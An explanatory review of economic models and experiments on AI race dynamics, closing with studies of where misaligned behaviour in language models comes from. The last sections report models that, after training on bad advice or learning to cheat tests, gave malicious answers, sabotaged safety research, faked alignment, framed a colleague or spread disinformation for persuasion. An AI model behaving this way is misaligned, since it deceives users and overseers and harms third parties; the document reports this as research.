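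The labs compete for a prize, commercial leadership, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it. If three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance. If all three labs speed up equally, their odds don't change.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs would destroy the value of all of them. When a lab decides whether to speed up, it counts only the loss of its own business, which leaves out two thirds of the industry's loss and all of the loss to the rest of humanity.

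Gan then asks how much hazard another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab the answer is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less the labs value money that arrives a month later. κ measures how strongly the contest rewards a head start, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only one Nth of the industry's loss. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ of 0.075 and π of 0.5, the two terms are 0.75 and 7.5 percent, which add up to about 8.3 percent a month. A single rule for all three labs would require a reduction of only 0.25 percent a month, because the labs would together count the whole loss and none would gain ground on another.

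The table shows the resulting pace in each case. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates, and Gan reports the other figures.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete for the prize but count the hazard they now ignore | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
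| Labs ignore that hazard but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One pace for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One pace for all three, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In these cases, every lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety. If every lab had to spend 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent with racing and 4.1 percent with a common pace.

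The last row matters because nobody expects foreign competitors to wait almost six years. A country that could delay by only one year would get less than half of the benefit.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

In the model, having all labs move at a common pace lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. The share of this reduction attributed to competition depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the reward for speed first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which achieves 91 percent of the reduction. If the labs first start taking into account the hazard they ignore, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing competition after that accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

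The order of removal matters so much because the two pressures multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the loss behaves as if every gain from speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large. The contest also matters less if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent.

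The result hardest to reconcile with the profit diagnosis comes from a case where the labs move at a common pace but still maximise profit. Gan sets that pace to maximise the three labs' combined value, giving no weight to customers or anyone else who might die. The risk still falls from 75 to 6 percent, because an industry that has destroyed itself earns nothing. In this model, most of the danger comes from companies competing for profit, and much less from their wanting it, which fits the race diagnosis better.

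Profit does more harm if investors are impatient. Gan assumes a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which is low for a risky business. At 33 percent a year, by the same equations, a united industry would choose the pace in the table's second row and accept a 33 percent chance of catastrophe, even without rivals. But a government or a charity could also be in a hurry, for instance because its leaders wanted to see the result in their lifetimes.

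A bigger problem with using the model to explain why companies are moving so fast is that Gan didn't measure how strongly the contest rewards speed. Gan assumed that labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, then set κ to the value that would make them choose that share. It would take very strong pressure to make companies knowingly accept a 75 percent chance of destroying themselves, but they may think the danger is much smaller. Gan finds that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the ignored hazard are enough to push labs beyond the 50 percent share, even without a contest. The survey medians of 5 to 10 percent are below that level.

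### Shared findings and one careful lab

Gan finds that either a binding rule or having every lab publish its capability findings immediately would slow all the labs to the common pace. Publishing gives all the labs the same knowledge, so none can get ahead and the contest ends. Each lab's research then also advances everyone's AI and adds to a danger they all share, so no lab has a reason to ignore part of the hazard.

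Gan's result assumes the ideal case, in which labs publish all their research immediately. If they published late or kept some research private, a lab could again gain a head start. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. Because it covers only misalignment, it omits the danger that terrorists would use the published research. The result is useful mainly for showing that secrecy intensifies the race, and it would be a poor argument for publishing everything.

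If only one of the three labs adopts the slow common pace, its rivals reduce their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve. A promise to go slowly wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by breaking it. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

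Gan's model is relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's structure. If the charity had kept full control and made OpenAI as cautious as possible while two commercial rivals carried on, most of the danger in the model would remain, though an 18-point reduction would still be well worthwhile.

### When rivals would pause

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why coordination among AI developers is difficult. It begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

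Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a fuller answer in a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They model two companies that care only about profit and can change their development speed at any time, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the companies' full speed. There is no danger while the leading AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

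Whether they hold back depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. In the simplest version the hazard beyond the safe limit is constant, and there are two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and 1 − g is how much faster racing is than keeping pace with safety. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1:

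- If the hazard is below 0.5, the growth from racing is worth more to both companies than the danger costs them, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between 0.5 and 1, the companies may race or hold back. Both would do better at the safe pace, but a company that slowed down alone against a rival determined to race would just fall behind.
- Above 1, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint still is.

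So two entirely selfish companies could stop racing without a new owner or a government order, but only if they believed the danger was great and each could see what the other was doing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough late. If the delay is six months and companies doing safety research advance at half of full speed, a company that breaks an informal agreement to hold back can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay.

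Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. It rises to 67 percent if they know everyone's. But those teams set their safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. A model in which companies watch each other over months or years and can respond to restraint with restraint seems more realistic. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can test whether people respond this way.

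### If safety research does not pay off

Gan's 6 percent depends on the assumption that time spent on safety research reliably reduces risk, which proponents of the technical diagnosis doubt. Gan derived the rate of reduction from another AI Futures Project estimate, that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated this cut as the effect of a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. Gan (2026) acknowledges in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that nobody has measured this productivity.

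The companion paper has a simple formula for the value of a short delay:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the rate at which research reduces later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model for another month. At the start of the period, Gan's numbers give 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the result is −0.002, so delay makes matters slightly worse because people spend another month with a dangerous model and learn nothing.

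The next table applies Gan's formula for longer pauses to a year-long pause. The chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe after a year's pause |
|---|---:|
| As Gan assumes | 40% |
| Half of that | 57% |
| None | 76% |

A useless pause does little harm at the start, when the AI is still relatively weak, but would do more near the end. Even with productive research, a pause at the usual level of safety spending is no longer worthwhile after about month 16 of the 18, because the current model is already very dangerous and there is little further hazard to prevent.

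In the model with three labs, if safety research is useless, delay is harmful at every pace of development. Neither racing labs nor a united industry would slow down, and removing the prize would not change the danger. This case expresses Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with alchemists mathematically. The same model can therefore support either diagnosis, since haste accounts for nearly all the danger if safety research works as well as Gan assumes, and for none of it if the research doesn't work at all.

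Between those extremes, coordination can become more valuable when safety research is less productive. When Gan lowers that productivity by a quarter, the risk from racing rises to 89 percent, but labs that keep a common pace slow down further, which holds the risk to 7.4 percent. The benefit of coordinating grows from 69 to about 82 percentage points. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but not hopeless therefore has a particularly strong reason to worry about the race.

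That calculation sets no time limit for the labs. In the companion paper, Gan considers a government that promises both to keep the hazard under a fixed ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. Without any protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling would take at least 17 months of nothing but safety research, and the government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the government cannot keep both promises under any rule. A charity or a state laboratory under the same limits would fail as well.

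Armstrong and colleagues' older model similarly assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can reach total safety. Suppose instead that present methods can't take any team beyond a safety level of 0.3. Reducing enmity would then improve safety only until the leader reached that limit. A leader with a lead of 0.4 would choose 0.3 whether enmity was 1 or 0.5, and making peace between the rivals would still leave a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of only 0.1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 would raise safety from 0.1 to 0.2.

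Slow safety research also makes companies less willing to wait for it. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a constant hazard of 0.9 makes restraint possible when safety research moves at half of full speed. If it moves at only 5 percent of full speed, the thresholds rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and the companies race at the same hazard because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up nearly all their growth. A technical problem can therefore cause a race that looks like greed from the outside.

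Better safety research can in turn speed up the race. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their pace. But the labs respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. MIRI and others who hold the technical diagnosis are unlikely to accept this assumption.

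### Whether more competition would make AI safer

In most of these models, breaking up a few powerful companies or helping new ones challenge them makes AI less safe, contrary to what people who blame those companies for the danger might hope.

With more teams, the leader is less likely to be far ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues' formula makes its safety depend on its lead. If capabilities are random between 0 and 1 and everyone knows them, their equations give these chances of disaster:

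| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two | 67% | 42% |
| Five | 83% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five does about as much harm as halving the enmity does good.

In Gan's model, two labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With three labs, the chance is 75 percent. With four or five, each lab puts all its compute except its safety share into capability research, and the chance reaches 81 percent. An extra lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the industry's loss that each lab takes into account. Gan assumes here that a new lab adds no hazard just by existing. If each lab does bring its own hazard, labs may race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

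Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. Beyond a certain number of competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect building the AI to do them more harm than good, because a company that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's disaster and would lose its chance to win.

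Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams know their own capability but not their rivals'. In that case, extra teams make the race safer if skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. But AI companies constantly test each other's products, so they know a good deal about their rivals.

A monopoly would not necessarily be safe. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that two rivals will always take the technology at least as far as a single company would, but the single company stops only when the extra profit from another step no longer makes up for the danger. If a step would raise all its future profits by 2 percent, the company will accept nearly a 2 percent chance of disaster. Removing the rivals ends the race, but the company still doesn't account for the harm a disaster would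 do to everyone else, so the profit diagnosis is partly right even in this case.

The models also leave out some arguments for competition. In Gan's model, labs don't lose customers when their products are unsafe, and none of these models measures the danger of one company having too much power. But customers can punish only the faults they notice, so competition probably does more to improve everyday reliability than to prevent a catastrophe.

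The kind of competitor that joins the race also matters. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that put safety before speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful. Gan is less certain that rivals would respond that way, and finds that when three labs start out equal, slight restraint by one has almost no effect on the other two. With a smaller prize, they would speed up. A public project might therefore help if it were cautious, but one that aimed to win would add another competitor to the race.

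## Laboratory games in which players trade speed for safety

Researchers who model AI races assume that developers take more risks when a rival is close behind or cutting corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested whether people behave this way. They recruited players online, paired them and asked each to represent a company racing a competitor to "technological supremacy".

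In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but if only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected average of nine. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

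After the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

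The researchers' formulas give these average earnings, in points, for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum chance of a setback is 60 percent, two players do much better if both stay Safe, but neither wants to be the only one playing Safe. A player could do better still by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe. That one move would win the whole prize, with a 7 percent chance of a setback at the 60 percent maximum and a 10 percent chance at the 90 percent maximum.

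### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions before collecting any data, and neither came true. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose it 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent and 55.8 percent at 60 percent. They also expected a player's appetite for risk to affect these choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. That pick did not predict how often the player chose Unsafe.

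The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. In a simple comparison, this was significantly more often than in either of the other groups, so players may have taken the risk into account. But 69 percent of the players in the added group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

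This is hard to reconcile with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that rivals could hold back if they believed the danger was great enough. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no visible difference. But these players were strangers with a few rounds to play and no way to make an agreement.

### The rival's last move

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. This analysis was exploratory, and researchers who examine many patterns will find some by chance. The table gives the results from their fullest model. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if no association existed.

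| What had happened | Coefficient | Odds of choosing Unsafe | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | +0.607 | 84% higher | 0.002 |
| The player was one step further ahead | −0.296 | 26% lower | 0.048 |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | +0.217 | 24% higher | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

Based on the first coefficient, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have about a 65 percent chance of doing so after the rival played Unsafe.

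The result in the second row, which gives the paper its title, is weaker than it looks. The coefficient applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. When the player's own last move was Unsafe and the rival's was Safe, it changes to +0.170, so players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. The result also stops being significant if the model leaves out the first-round choice. Because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe rather than by random assignment, it is hard to separate the effect of leading from the habits of the people who lead.

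Even the rival's influence shrinks in the preregistered type of model (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057). That model accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so some of the apparent copying may be a lasting difference between pairs. The tendency to follow a rival is still the experiment's best-supported result. It fits the race diagnosis, though players might also copy an Unsafe move out of resentment or because it had shown them a good strategy.

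### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17 percent of choices for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. It made up 56 percent for people and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models.

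GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it played differently. In a statistical model predicting each player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied far more. A computer sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and human players used all of them, while the two Claude models kept almost entirely to the same two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas the human players did not respond to danger in this way.

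The models chose Unsafe far more often when the prompt described a company's executive as more willing to take risks. From the most cautious description to the boldest, the share of Unsafe choices rose by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' own appetite for risk had made almost no difference to their choices.

The Gemini models' recklessness doesn't prove that racing can happen without greed, even though a language model can't spend a prize. The prompts described companies, payoffs and a prize, and the models learned from human writing about such things. They may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well one other small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood it. That model recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22.2 percent of the time.

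The study also included races among three, four and five copies of a model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Most of the formal models predict a steady rise as competitors are added. Neither GPT model showed one, but adding players also changed the payoffs, so these results are poor evidence against the formal models.

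Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote this study. Its reanalysis of the human data gave almost exactly the original coefficients, which confirms the calculations, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with new people.

### What the game leaves out

In every version of the human experiment, each player received a fixed £2 and a bonus of up to £5. Most of what a player could earn in the race came from winning it, so someone who wanted the money and someone who only wanted to win would have had the same reason to choose Unsafe.

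Every version also involved rivalry, because nobody played alone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, yet they conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. The experiment can't show how much that would help, because it never reduced the pressure. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, but the researchers are unlikely to be hiding inconvenient results, since they first report that their own predictions failed.

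The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the game lacked the externality that both Gan's model and the case for blaming profit rely on. The loser of a race never faced a setback, so a player who was far behind could choose Unsafe without danger unless it led to a tie or a win. An AI catastrophe would kill the losers too, so the game may exaggerate how reckless a company becomes when it falls behind. It also did not test how people behave when strangers bear the risk.

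A pair that always chose Safe also had no chance of a setback, which amounts to assuming that the technical diagnosis is wrong. A game that tested that diagnosis would need some danger that remained however careful the players were. But the researchers would have to make up the size of that danger, so no game of this type can measure the residual risk from AI.

### An experiment that could separate profit from rivalry

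To tell the two pressures apart, researchers would have to change one while holding the other fixed. The simplest design randomly assigns players to four groups that all face the same choice between Safe and Unsafe. The percentages are invented to illustrate how often each group might choose Unsafe.

| | No rival | A rival whose progress is visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Fixed fee, whatever happens** | 20% | 30% |
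| **Pay that rises with the player's own progress** | 40% | 70% |

In this example, profit alone adds 20 percentage points and rivalry alone adds 10. Together they add 50, so 20 of those points appear only when both pressures are present. As with the two pressures in Gan's model, removing either one would eliminate those 20 points, so crediting them to profit or to rivalry would be arbitrary.

The design needs two more features to resemble AI development. A setback should destroy something that belongs to outsiders, such as a donation promised to a charity, whether or not the reckless player wins. The researchers should also assign head starts at random, which would show whether falling behind causes people to take risks. They could measure the effect of a winner-take-all prize by adding a fifth group in which only the winner gets paid.

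Nobody appears to have run this experiment as an AI race. Studies of office work and investing have tried parts of it.

### Contests for rank without pay

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, compared the two groups in the top row. They paid people a flat wage of about one euro per two-minute period to decode numbers into letters. The work was dull, and participants could read a magazine instead without losing pay. They worked harder when they knew they would see how they ranked in a group of three.

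In some versions, participants could spend part of their wage on fake output that raised their own score, or on reducing the scores of others. Some did, although a higher rank earned them nothing. So rivalry can lead people to misconduct even when it loses them money. But the victims lost only their place in a ranking, and doing that to a stranger takes less callousness than endangering their life.

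The bottom row has a closer parallel in finance. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, asked 204 finance professionals to divide money between a safe asset and a risky one over eight periods. Some saw only their own results. Others had the same pay but also saw an anonymous ranking of six people, and a third set competed in a tournament where the ranking decided their pay and the bottom three got nothing. Participants could borrow to invest more than they had:

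| Arrangement | Average share in the risky asset |
|---|---:|
| Paid on own results, no ranking | 87.8% |
| Paid on own results, with a ranking worth nothing | 104.1% |
| Paid according to rank | 110.8% |

The ranking alone produced most of the increase, and the further rise in the tournament was not statistically significant. When the ranking did not affect pay, professionals put about 5.7 percentage points more into the risky asset for each place lower they ranked. This looks like fear of falling behind, since extra pay can't explain it.

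The published version of the paper (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) covers 657 professionals and 432 students. Both the ranking and the tournament made professionals who were behind take more risks, while only the tournament affected students. Rivalry without a prize therefore affects some people and not others. The people who run AI companies may be more like the professionals, but that is a guess. The 2016 draft leaves open whether finance attracts competitive people or makes them competitive. If high pay attracts competitive people, profit might fill a company with people who care about rank, and they would presumably still care about it if the company became a charity.

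In a later experiment, reported in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2020), 805 professionals chose between a certain gain of $2.25 and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of gaining $9 and a 25 percent chance of losing $18, which has the same average value. Three quarters of them were investing for real clients, who had agreed to cover any losses. Rank had no effect on pay, and the computer assigned starting ranks at random, which avoids the main weakness of the evidence on falling behind in the AI race game.

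Professionals with a low rank gambled more, even with a client's money. On the study's statistical scale, each place further down the ranking raised the tendency to gamble by 0.111 when they invested for themselves and by 0.066 when the screen reminded them of the client. For a group paid a flat $45 whatever happened, the increase was 0.022, too small to distinguish from zero. Removing the financial reward may have removed the effect of rivalry too, but the difference between 0.066 and 0.022 could easily be chance, and Kirchler and colleagues call the evidence weak and tentative. The flat fee also did not make people more cautious overall, since the flat-fee professionals near the top of the ranking seem to have gambled more with a client's money than professionals of the same rank did with their own.

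## Experiments on where misaligned behaviour comes from

Claim (b), that profit makes the systems misaligned, is about how training affects a model, not how rankings and bonuses affect the people who build it. Researchers can test this claim by choosing the training signal themselves. If a model becomes misaligned after training that had no commercial purpose, profit isn't necessary for misalignment, though it could still be a common cause.

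### Bad advice that spreads

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. After this training, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

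Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated this at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers, then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The copies trained on incorrect answers became misaligned in every field, and those trained on correct answers did not. When the researchers asked a copy fine-tuned only on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its list included robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

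In this training, the model only imitated examples. The training involved no customers, prices, rivals or rewards. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, and gave it points for inaccurate replies. It became misaligned too. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the misaligned behaviour probably came from something the model had already learned.

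"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" reports a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that it calls a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made copies that fine-tuning had misaligned behave better. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. A model trained to give bad advice may learn to do so by imitating someone who would give it, and so pick up that character's other traits. If this is right, any developer who pretrains on ordinary human writing faces the problem.

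Later studies measured how often models give misaligned answers after training on bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27 percent of questions outside the training subject after fine-tuning on bad medical advice or reckless sports advice, and 35 percent after risky financial advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 3, a model from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. The model rarely gave misaligned answers before their training, but about 45 percent of its answers were misaligned after training on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. Training on 5 percent of the examples, roughly 300, produced a similar rate. They also tested models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, and all became misaligned.

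These experiments show what training can do, but not what it usually does. The researchers wrote the bad advice on purpose, and no company would knowingly sell a model trained on thousands of wrong answers. The effect is also easy to weaken. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training examples were ordinary conversations, and only one of six models showed a significant effect, with 18 percent of its answers misaligned. Wang and colleagues used 200 good examples to reverse the damage from training on insecure code.

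### Cheating on training tasks

Developers are more likely to reward cheating by accident than on purpose. When a model learns to program, an automatic procedure usually runs its code against tests and gives the model points for passing. If the tests have a weakness, the model can earn the points without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes their method. The team told a version of Anthropic's model Claude about possible cheats, either in its instructions or through documents added to its training. They then trained it on real programming tasks from the company's own collection that they knew were open to cheating. Versions that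 learned to cheat also misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because Anthropic keeps both Claude and the tasks private. Golechha and colleagues, of the British government's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with OLMo 3 and with OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which anyone can download. In one of their six tests of wider misbehaviour, the model works for a trading firm and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague. The table gives results from some of their most misaligned models. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

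| Model | How it knew of the cheats | Average rate of misbehaviour, six tests | Framed the colleague |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo 3 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 18% |
| OLMo 3 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% |
| OLMo 3 7B, two runs | Documents | 10.0% and 12.8% | 39% and 65% |
| OLMo 3 32B, two runs | Documents | 5.7% and 6.3% | 15% and 25% |

For comparison, the researchers gave other copies the same training with the cheats disabled. Among the models that had read the documents, those that learned to cheat framed the colleague significantly more often than those copies did. Overall, though, learning to cheat did not consistently lead to other misbehaviour. When the researchers accidentally combined the instructions with the documents, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat, but its average rate of misbehaviour fell. Wang and colleagues also found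 that a model that cheated on real coding tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly malicious. Researchers are less likely to publish failed attempts, so the published rates may make the effect look more common than it is.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating was the way to score. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time, and their scores for wider misbehaviour had risen to between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

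In other runs, Jose and Stastny added a line to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, a method MacDiarmid and colleagues had tried on Claude. Llama still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to. The tasks and points were the same in both versions, and only whether the cheating broke the rules differed, which suggests that the wider misbehaviour comes from learning to be a rule-breaker. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such a line in their own models. Jose and Stastny also tried a more ambitious remedy, which made things worse. They first trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented this kind of cheating as useful to developers. Llama then spoke well of cheating, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

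Profit has no obvious role in these results. Every developer wants code that passes its tests, including a charity that gives its models away. An extra line in the instructions costs almost nothing, so a company has no commercial reason to leave it out. Haste may matter more when developers prepare the training data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that a model can learn to cheat if only 1 percent of the examples it imitates contain cheating, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens the habit and spreads it to other kinds of task. A developer in a hurry is more likely to miss that 1 percent, because finding it takes time.

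### Rewarding sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using success with an audience as the training signal. The three tasks were pitching an electronic product, writing a statement for an election candidate, and writing a social media post about a news story. The title refers to an essay that uses the god Moloch as a symbol of destructive competition.

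The training worked as follows:

1. The model received a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote two messages based on it.
2. Another AI model, imitating 20 people with different backgrounds, commented on the messages and chose between them.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In one version they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.
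4. They tested the trained model on 1,024 new items per task and had a third AI model check its messages for harmful content.

The next table covers the version that learned from the comments. An untrained model would win 50 percent of contests against itself.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
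| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Election | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in the posts. All this happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description hadn't mentioned the material.

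El and Zou's summary sounds more dramatic. It reports 6.3 percent more sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and 7.5 percent more engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. For sales and elections, the gain comes from one trained model and the harm from another, although figures from the same model point the same way. The increases in harm are also measured from low starting rates. The 188.6 percent increase was a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts, while disinformation fell in Llama's posts.

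The audience was artificial, but El and Zou checked one result with people and found that the training did make the pitches more persuasive. Participants compared pairs of pitches from the original Llama and the trained one, and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent.

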